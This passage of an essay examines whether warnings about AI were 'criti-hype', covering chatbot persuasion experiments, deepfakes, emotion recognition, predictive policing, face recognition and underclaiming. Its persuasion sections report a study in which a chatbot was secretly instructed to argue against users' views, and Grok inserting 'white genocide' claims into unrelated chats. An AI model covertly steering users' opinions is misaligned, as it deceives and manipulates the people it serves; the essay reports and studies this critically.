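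Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the elections of 2023 and 2024. They thought politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They attributed the alarm partly to a recurring cycle of panics about new technology and partly to the "third-person effect", our tendency to think other people are easier to fool than we are.

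They mainly argue that changing voters' minds is hard with any tool. They cite 49 field experiments on American general elections in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with little effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that cheaper propaganda would transform elections. It also gives some reason to doubt that chatbots would sway many votes, because several of the field experiments tested personal contact, where voters could argue and get an answer. However, none of the experiments involved a chatbot.

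The warnings may themselves have done some damage. During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a large crowd, although thousands of people had been there. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes the irony that people called a real picture fake after months of warnings about AI fakery. Public figures can exploit such doubts by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". One incident cannot show that the warnings caused the doubt, but critics who exaggerate how common convincing fakes are make this excuse more plausible.

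### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots came from a team at the AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to change their mind. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

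The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points. Many people may have moved a little without changing sides, so the figure does not mean that the model converted 12 people in every 100. The effect is still large compared with any in the research on political advertising. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

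Harari had expected AI to tailor its messages precisely to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in several ways, including telling the model what the participant thought and why, and training it on people's age, gender and politics. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never as much as one point.

Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to participants' moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that draws people out about their own experiences.

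When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But another model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models were persuasive.

The team also built something a little like AlphaPersuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies each time and send the best one. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested, but only about 0.6 for models that AI companies had already refined. The gain was far smaller than AlphaGo's improvement, though the method did not use self-play and so doesn't rule out Raskin's idea. A more worrying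 result was that a small, freely available model became as persuasive as a much larger commercial one from the previous year. People with modest resources could use the same method and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

### AI against debating champions

Raskin compared AI with the best human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later tested that comparison directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), running four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up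 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed four points ahead. Across the main attitude experiments, none of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually was reliably better than the AI.

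The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered much less, and participants were bad at telling when a partner was making things up.

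The AI could also get people to act, at least on a small scale. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a chat with a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had worked for that charity for years.

These results are striking, but the study's conditions favored the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and manner, and nobody in the study was talking to a friend or a trusted doctor. The participants had also agreed to take part. Even so, the AI could not persuade everyone. Of the people who opposed a position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That is far more than the 24% to 34% whom the human groups won over, but more than half still did not support the position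 minutes after the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nobody has to debate a chatbot in ordinary life, so for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and an app. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, in which people got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

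- One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The last used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

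The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Suppose again that 1,000 people's scores follow a bell curve around a midpoint. The covert campaign would move about 14 of them across it, and the open conversation about 141. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument raised the yes vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, and a single open conversation raised it by 21.

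One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the subject because it is connected to jobs, money and AI, which people do discuss, but after five weeks only a third of users had come across it. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

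Lack of exposure to the intended argument explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase (0.034 ÷ 0.51) gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard it, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also less persuasive than a debate, and the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

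The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while people in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.1. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that some of the persuasion had worn off.

Users with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose customers by secretly manipulating them. These users did not use the chatbot any less, but participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so their usage is a poor guide to what paying customers would do.

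### From a study to an electorate

The three projects' findings are compatible because a conversation can be persuasive without changing much in society. Survey researchers can pay people to listen, but campaigns have to win their attention. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. People who do raise politics tend to be the most interested in it, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

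In these experiments, the AI also argued for one side with nobody making the opposing case. In an election, the opposing party can run its own chatbot, and friends, newspapers and party loyalties also influence voters. If both sides have equally good systems, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions their systems will argue for.

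The persuasive effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 project, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The increase in donations had also disappeared. It is unusual for a single chat to have any effect ten months later, but the remaining effect was much smaller than the headline figure.

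As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign persuades one voter in 20 (an invented figure) to have a conversation like those in the study. Opinion across the electorate would move by 12.9 × 0.05, or about 0.65 points, on the day of the conversation. If the vote were ten months away, 1.9 × 0.05, or about 0.1 points, would remain by then, even before counting the other side's replies. A campaign would do better to talk to people in the final week.

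Some factors could make AI persuasion more influential. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and repeated open conversations might have a cumulative effect or at least keep the effect from fading. Campaigns are reportedly already using AI to text with voters. As with advertising, a tiny shift could decide a very close election.

### Which warnings were criti-hype

The claim that deepfakes would swing the 2024 elections was an exaggeration, at least in the strong form that Jourová gave it. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed any results, and most deception did not need AI. OpenAI had helped to start the alarm in 2019 by holding back GPT-2, partly because of the danger of misinformation, but not everyone who raised the alarm got it from the industry. A reporter who relied on OpenAI's word was spreading criti-hype, while someone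 who drew too large a conclusion from the fake Biden call was simply wrong. Farid's forecast, which left the size of the effect unknown, was reasonable.

Marcus predicted that AI would produce persuasive lies on a huge scale. The $1 phone call shows he was right about production, and later research supports him on persuasion, since false claims worked about as well as true ones. He overstated the case only if he meant that the lies would soon change results. His argument didn't depend on a booster's view of AI, because an unintelligent system can still write falsehoods cheaply.

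In March 2023, Raskin said that AI would become better than any human at persuasion. A review published that year found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and Raskin described no experiment that showed otherwise. By 2026 there was good evidence that AI is more persuasive than even champions in short written conversations. A critic who makes the claim today can cite tests by researchers who don't sell the models. The later evidence doesn't make Raskin's original remark well founded, but because of it, critics should no longer dismiss the claim as hype.

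Whether Raskin's remark was criti-hype at the time depends on its source. Harris and Raskin said that worried people in the industry had asked them to speak, and they quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic on how fast AI was improving, so that part of their account came partly from the industry. AlphaPersuade seems to have been their own extrapolation from a board game, which makes it an unsupported claim by critics rather than one taken from a company's advertising.

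Harari's forecast that AI would manipulate people by knowing their weaknesses and winning their love has fared worst so far. In the experiments, the models persuaded people by making many claims, and knowing personal details hardly helped. Velez and colleagues gave people a month to grow comfortable with a chatbot assistant, and those who trusted it were not clearly easier to persuade. But none of these experiments tested a long relationship with an artificial companion. Harari wrote that he would not dwell on AI's benefits because its developers talked about them enough, and that his job was to point out the dangers. This is close to the division of labour that Vinsel complained about.

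The claim that computing power would decide elections after 2024 cannot be fully tested until 2028. The evidence available in 2023 did not justify making it confidently, and experiments since then make it unlikely that the side with more chips will automatically win. Simon, who had urged people not to panic, has kept the same priorities. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he accepts that AI is persuasive but worries more about elected leaders who break the law with impunity.

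The more realistic danger is that a company might quietly steer the users of its own chatbot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed immediately because the insertions were so clumsy. Velez and colleagues found that a subtler attempt had little effect, but they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects. Outsiders could look for this by regularly asking chatbots the same political questions and checking whether the answers change.

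## Claims that AI surveillance sees everything

Critics often describe AI surveillance as inescapable, with cameras that can identify people, read their emotions and predict what they will do next. Software can now recognise faces very well in good conditions. There is little evidence that it can read emotions from faces, and when journalists checked one widely sold crime-prediction program, its predictions were nearly always wrong. Whether the alarm is reasonable or criti-hype therefore depends on the product.

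### Reading feelings from faces

In 2024 Amazon and Microsoft offered software that they said could predict people's emotions. The Israeli company Faception said it could tell from a photograph whether someone was a terrorist, and called its method "objective like blood testing". Maanas Sharma, who collected these examples in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such products "Impossible AI" because no engineering could make them work.

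Sharma warns that critics of emotion recognition can help to sell it. Sharma's example is Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, who supposedly feared that the software would let governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. That fear might lead Congress to stop the police from using the software at protests but do nothing for job applicants or criminal suspects.

The reasoning is good, but the example seems mistaken. Sharma's source, *Facial recognition deployments with lax regulation under scrutiny worldwide* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2021), is a news digest copied from the trade site Biometric Update. The digest attributes the fear about dissidents to OpenGlobalRights, which publishes commentary on human rights. It mentions Merkley only as commenting on Chinese surveillance in general, such as drones, face recognition cameras and phone scans. He may have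 said something similar about emotions elsewhere, but not on this page.

The original article, OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies*, contains both criti-hype and an answer to it. It opens with a rally in Pyongyang where soldiers use cameras to identify "with certainty" who is faking love for the regime, and calls this scenario "not improbable". Later, it says the software would complete a dictator's control "if it worked", but is currently "highly flawed". It also calls for a complete ban, not one limited to protests.

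As others retold the story, they dropped those doubts and made the software sound more powerful each time, though nobody involved was trying to sell emotion recognition. In the digest, spotting dissidents "may become extremely easy". In Sharma's paper, the senator fears that governments will do it "hyper-accurately".

#### What a scowl can tell a computer

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions in 2019. Companies were then experimenting with software that tracked job applicants' faces during interviews. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), the reviewers thought such software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. A program can detect that the corners of a mouth have risen, but it could infer happiness from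 this only if people smiled when they were happy and at no other time. People also smile out of politeness or nerves.

Barrett's team later studied how famous actors portray emotions. If each emotion had its own expression, actors would scowl when they play anger and only then. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors used many different expressions for the same emotion, and that similar expressions did not reliably go with the same emotion.

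Some psychologists disagree with Barrett. In an older article, Keltner and a co-author defended the evidence that people everywhere interpret facial expressions in similar ways. If they are right, software could learn to label scowls as anger, as people do, and its vendor could honestly advertise a high score. But the score would measure only agreement with onlookers, who may be wrong about what the scowling person feels. The task would be even harder in Pyongyang, where cameras would have to detect the feelings behind expressions that people put on to fool observers.

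#### The European campaign

Sharma contrasts the senator's supposed fear with the campaign over the European Union's AI Act. The first draft mainly required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition on them. Critics objected that this risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis, since requiring notice implies that the product works. A large coalition of civil society groups then attacked the theory behind the software, that each emotion has a uniform outward sign.

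The final EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) describes the ban as applying to systems "intended to identify or infer" emotions or intentions. Regulators can therefore ban a product for its intended purpose without accepting that it works.

However, the campaigners won only part of what they wanted. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses, and companies may sell emotion recognition for other settings if they follow the rules for high-risk systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*. The Act also allows some police use, which Sharma attributes to political compromise. So a scientifically sound campaign also ended in a narrow ban. It protects employees but leaves protesters exposed, which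 is the opposite of the gap Sharma feared in America.

In June 2023, Ron Wyden, a Democratic US senator from Oregon, supported the European ban and called the technology "bunk science".

### Predicting crime

People who argue about whether a system is fair often assume that it works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise scholars, journalists and policymakers for this assumption. They write that deployed AI systems "often do not work", and that people propose making them more ethical without first asking whether they do anything useful. They used a set of case studies to classify the ways AI products fail. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces their classification and adds that some failures appear only in real use, so a system that does well in testing may still fail.

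PredPol, a predictive policing company later renamed Geolitica, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. In 2021 the news organisations The Markup and Gizmodo found that its predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. The finding was important, but readers could have concluded that the predictions were accurate and merely unfair, and that the remedy was to spread them more evenly.

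For The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime at the predicted location during a police shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

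The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) had to leave out the places that officers had visited. Geolitica claims that patrols deter crime, and the paper explains that when a patrolled street stays quiet, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol worked. The test covers only one town because, of the 38 police departments, only Plainfield's supplied enough data on where its officers had been. The exclusion hardly mattered there, since officers had visited just 129 of the predicted locations, and including them made no significant difference.

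Some of the failure was unavoidable because the software made so many predictions. It made about 80 a day for a town of 54,000 people, while the most crimes of any type reported in a single day was 22. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect program would have been wrong at least 58 times out of 80. The software could also have had a low success rate and still done better than chance. Checking this would require knowing how often randomly chosen locations, or an experienced officer's guesses, would have been right.

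Some successes could also have been missed because the crimes went unreported. Victims in the United States report less than half of violent and property crimes to the police. Even if only a third of the crimes in Plainfield had been reported, and the unreported ones followed the same pattern, the success rate would have been below 1.5%.

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of Geolitica's software and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used it often, "if at all". Geolitica's website nevertheless quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said a robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location and that he loved "our successes". A critic who cited that testimonial to warn that police could now foresee crimes would have been spreading criti-hype. Citing The Markup's 2021 investigation to argue that the software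 sent police to poor neighbourhoods would not be criti-hype, because that criticism does not depend on the software's accuracy.

The Plainfield result comes from one small town and one product, which its maker withdrew at the end of 2023, so it cannot show that every method of forecasting crime fails. Criminologists at Rutgers University, for example, developed a method that combines crime records with information about land use. It is less ambitious than trying to predict where the next robbery will be, and more useful. In Newark, it showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a housing organisation used the results to decide where to build.

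### Recognising faces

Face recognition, by contrast, often does what its makers say. The best evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests companies' software on images the companies have not seen.

In films, computers identify someone in a crowded arena from grainy video, but "that is often not the reality", NIST wrote in 2017 in a text republished as Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*. Seven years later, NIST ran newer software on the same footage, much of which showed people walking past cameras rather than posing for them. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) report how often the best software failed to find a person who was in the database.

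| Scene | Size of database | Best miss rate in 2015 | Best miss rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The figures are rounded, and they depend on how many false matches the tester allows. In the sports arena, NIST set the software to a level that produced 200 false matches. Accuracy also depends on distance. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but significantly less accurate at 650 metres and beyond.

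Software does even better with good photographs. Grother, Ngan and Watson show in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that one developer's miss rate in a database of 1.6 million fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with false alarms held at 1%. They say a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. Twins are an exception, and software often fails to match adults with photographs taken when they were children.

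Ordinary products are also good at the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. In NIST results from March 2026, covered in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a program ranked near the middle of more than 350 missed about 1% of genuine matches between border photographs. The program was set to allow one false match in a million comparisons.

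Independent tests therefore support critics who say that a government can identify people from photographs of a demonstration. Merkley has made this kind of claim himself. With Senators Wyden and Ed Markey, he asked the immigration agency ICE to stop using a face recognition app on officers' phones (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Wyden, Merkley and Markey Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025). According to his office, he and Wyden wrote in a 2026 letter to Meta about smart glasses that federal agencies were already using such tools to identify people at lawful protests. The technology is capable of this, and people can check whether the agencies are using it that way.

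A critic who warned in 2015 that cameras could find anyone in a crowd was exaggerating, because the best software then missed about a quarter of the people it was meant to find in a sports arena. The warning has more support today, but "anyone, anywhere" is still an exaggeration, because the software needs a usable view of the face and a photograph to compare it with.

#### Accurate software and wrongful suspicion

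A system with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera and 5 of them are on a watch list. If the software finds all 5 and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, it also flags about 100 people who are not on the list, so about 95% of its alerts are wrong. The operator can set the software to require a closer match. If that reduces false alarms to one in 10,000, the software flags only about one person by mistake, but it will miss more of the people on the list.

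The errors affect some groups more than others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that in searches of a database of border photographs, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as European women. This was partly because the database contained over three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them. But NIST also points to results in which the gap was no more than threefold, so buyers can choose software with a smaller gap.

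NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid as an example of how face recognition performs outside the laboratory. The Federal Trade Commission found that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using such systems for five years. Grother and colleagues also mention Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, two men whom police arrested after face searches pointed to the wrong person. Detectives often use software that lists the most similar faces in a database, whether or not the right person is there. If he isn't, the software may rank a stranger first. In 2017, NIST reported Grother's advice that trained experts should check the matches.

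These mistakes are consistent with the evidence that face recognition is powerful. They happen partly because the technology is usually right, so detectives and shop assistants are less inclined to question it.

### China's social credit system

Western accounts have often exaggerated China's social credit system. China has never had a single national score that AI calculates from everything a citizen buys, says and does, though many news stories described one. The government announced a plan for social credit in 2014, and a collection of blacklists, business regulations and local experiments followed. Some cities gave residents points, but the best-known penalties, such as bans on buying plane tickets, came largely from a court list that doesn't require AI. It named people who had not obeyed judgments, typically by failing to pay a debt.

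Whether the inflated accounts were criti-hype depends on where each writer got the story. Chinese officials had promised a system that would reward the trustworthy and restrict the untrustworthy everywhere, so a journalist who treated the plan as a finished system was drawing on its promoters' claims. Other writers confused the government's plan with a private company's customer-rating scheme. That error did not repeat a company claim, because the company had not said it was running the state's system.

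Chinese surveillance is severe even though some claims about its AI are exaggerated. *China’s persecution of Uyghurs is preview of wider surveillance scheme, lawmakers say*, from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, quotes Merkley calling China "the most pervasive surveillance state the world has ever seen" and attributing this to AI, blockchain and cloud computing. That list resembles a technology company's marketing. But the same article describes arbitrary arrests, phone scans, cameras and an extensive police presence in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. Police who can stop people in the street, search their phones and detain them without trial can repress them without AI that sees everything.

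### Language models that read messages

Language models make a different kind of monitoring practical. Governments and companies have long been able to collect more messages than their staff could read. A model can summarise and translate those messages, and can find the ones about a particular subject even when the writers avoid obvious keywords. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, which shows that the company took this possibility seriously but is not evidence of how accurate such monitoring would be.

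Critics should separate three tasks that the phrase "AI monitoring" tends to combine:

- Finding messages in which people openly discuss a protest is well within the abilities of current models.
- Working out who wrote an anonymous post is harder, and depends on how much the person has written elsewhere under a real name.
- Predicting from someone's messages that they will commit a crime is the hardest, because very few people do, and many who write angrily never act.

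A fair test of the claim about anonymous posts would give a model accounts whose owners are known to the researchers but not revealed to the model. It would report how many owners the model named correctly, how many it named wrongly, and how often it declined to guess. The wrong names matter as much as the right ones because each could lead the police to visit the wrong person. A critic can cite such a test to raise a serious alarm without relying on a vendor, whereas a critic who cites only a sales presentation is in the same position as the reporters who believed Cambridge Analytica.

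### Harm from systems that fail

A system that doesn't work can still hurt people when someone acts on its results. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crimes where none occur is "a destructive issue", because bad things can happen wherever police are sent. The Markup cites a study which found that Black and Latino boys who had been stopped by police suffered more distress and later committed more offences. Another study found that people in New York neighbourhoods where police used more force made fewer calls to the city's helpline for matters such as potholes and tax bills. A program that sends officers to the wrong streets would expose more people to such encounters for no benefit, though neither study was about software.

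Emotion recognition creates suspicion in a similar way. OpenGlobalRights warns that misreading a defendant's face could contribute to a false conviction, and mentions researcher Kate Crawford's comparison of the technology to the polygraph. The comparison also helps explain self-censorship. A suspect who believes that a polygraph works may confess for fear of being caught, even if the machine is worthless. Similarly, people who believe that cameras can detect disloyalty may stay away from a demonstration, whether or not the cameras can detect it.

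Exaggerating the power of AI surveillance can cause the harm that critics warn about. Telling dissidents that the state sees everything may frighten them into silence, which is what the state wanted the cameras for. By contrast, exaggerating the power of an advertisement may help a company find customers, but it does not make the advertisement more persuasive. Some governments also promote their surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes of Biometric Surveillance* notes that American agencies have been "touting" their use of AI against political activists and immigrants. Such agencies are boosters of the technology, so reporters should check their claims as they would a start-up's.

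It is uncertain how much self-censorship results. An investigation in Singapore by the publication Rest of World, summarised in the digest on Merkley's site, found that many people felt unsafe voicing dissent as surveillance spread. Merkley and Wyden warned Meta that face recognition could "chill lawful dissent". The finding and the warning are both plausible, but neither measures how many people kept quiet or separates fear of cameras from fear of the police and courts behind them. Researchers could learn more by telling some participants accurately what a camera system can do, giving others the vendor's description, and asking both groups whether they would attend a lawful protest.

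Critics can describe these harms without granting that the technology works. They can write that employers are rejecting people because of software that wrongly labels nervous applicants as dishonest, rather than that employers can now see applicants' hidden feelings. They can write that the police bought a crime-prediction algorithm that was wrong more than 99% of the time, rather than that an algorithm can predict where crime will happen. The accurate descriptions are also alarming, but vendors can't quote them in advertisements.

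Sharma wants campaigners to focus on the fact that such systems cannot work. That is good advice for software sold as able to detect criminality from a face, but risky for products that merely work badly today. Campaigners who opposed face recognition in 2015 only because it missed so many people would have lost their argument by 2024. They would have done better to argue both that it made too many mistakes and that the police should not track peaceful protesters even with error-free software.

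## Objections to the accusation and other ways to criticise

People who accuse others of criti-hype can also make mistakes. They may treat someone's motive for making a claim as proof that the claim is false, underrate the technology, or assume a danger was imaginary because somebody averted it. Some AI critics also think exaggeration is the wrong thing to argue about.

### Who gains from a claim

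An AI company gains when people believe that its models are powerful, but that doesn't mean the models are weak. An accuser who treats a warning as false just because it came from a company commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source. The four conditions for criti-hype guard against this by requiring separate proof that the claim is exaggerated.

The best reply is that motives do matter when the public has only the speaker's word. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into a bank's computers, and its maker then announces that it can. If the company would make this announcement with a probability of 90% if it were true, and 80% if it were false, your estimate should barely rise:

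(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

Suppose instead that the news comes from an independent laboratory that would have a 90% chance of reporting it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. Your estimate should then rise from 30% to about 79%. The company's interest is therefore a reason to give its announcement little weight, but it would justify an estimate below 30% only if the company were more likely to boast when it had nothing to show.

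Tone is no better a guide than motive to whether a claim is hype. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people about AI, observes that someone with real experience of the technology may describe it with mounting urgency, comparisons to historic catastrophes and sweeping predictions, which is the same form that hype takes. The observation is informal, and the author admits to having written that way too, but it is a useful warning against trying to recognise hype by its style.

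### Understating AI

Critics can also mislead people by making AI sound weaker than it is. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, called this "underclaiming" and showed how it happens in research on language processing, often as a reaction against hype.

For example, in 2017 two researchers added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test for software. The additions fooled software but not people, and the best system they tested fell from 81 points to 39 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

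Delays in research make this mistake easy. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of a very similar design scored 96%. Anyone who read the latest papers would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

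Researchers also build tests from questions that a particular model has already got wrong. Such tests help find weaknesses, but a low score is a poor measure of overall ability because the designers left out the questions the model could answer. Bowman criticises the "stochastic parrots" paper for citing results from similarly filtered data as evidence that language models understand nothing.

Some researchers may play down a system's abilities in the hope that nobody will use it. Bowman thinks this can easily backfire. For example, an employer might use software that sorts job applications quickly and, as far as the employer can see, well. A researcher who says the software doesn't work will lose the employer's trust, and the employer may then ignore the researcher's accurate warning that it discriminates against women. This is plausible, but Bowman documents misleading citations, not the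 loss of trust. Some underclaiming probably has nothing to do with hype, since anyone presenting a new method has a reason to make the old ones look bad.

(The paper acknowledges funding from Apple and from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Anyone who dismissed it on those grounds would still have to explain why 69 isn't more than 39.)

#### Forecasts of a stall

Bowman's warning has held up well against predictions that AI was about to stop improving. In March 2022 Gary Marcus suggested in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that building ever larger models might already be near the point of diminishing returns. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the length of software task that AI can complete has since grown from minutes to many hours. A reader who took the essay's title literally would have been unprepared for this progress. Marcus had hedged the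 forecast, though, and was right that unreliability would persist. He also recommended combining language models with more traditional software, and today's agents do something like that when they write and run programs.

At the end of 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed other people's forecasts for the year and found that those based on feelings about AI had done badly. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) writes that disliking AI is reasonable but leads people to assume that the technology must be useless or incompetent. This again confuses capability claims with value judgements, but here the dislike makes people underestimate the technology's capability.

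To prevent such errors, Bowman proposes that anyone describing an AI failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody had designed the test to trick it. Bowman doesn't propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to keep a model's successes in the next one and remove its failures.

Cory Doctorow breaks this rule in an October interview, Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026). He says that a language model playing chess will sometimes put a piece on a square where it already has one, because it doesn't know what a chessboard is. Earlier chatbots certainly made such moves. But he doesn't say which model he means or when anyone tested it, so the example cannot support a claim about AI in general.

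Hype is still unacceptable. Bowman calls it a real and harmful problem, and cites a 2018 paper that greatly overstated how close machine translation had come to human quality. A low estimate of what a technology can do can also be correct, as it was for the crime predictions in Plainfield. People who accuse others of criti-hype should support their low estimates with the same kind of evidence they demand for high ones.

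### Disasters that people prevent

A warning can look foolish if people act on it and the disaster never comes. The Year 2000 problem is the best-known example. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had frightened them for nothing.

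The fault was real, however. Engineers could demonstrate it by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. They missed it in a computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, which miscalculated mothers' ages in the first months of 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. But some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. So the warnings about faulty programs were sound, while those about collapsing power grids and general chaos were probably exaggerated.

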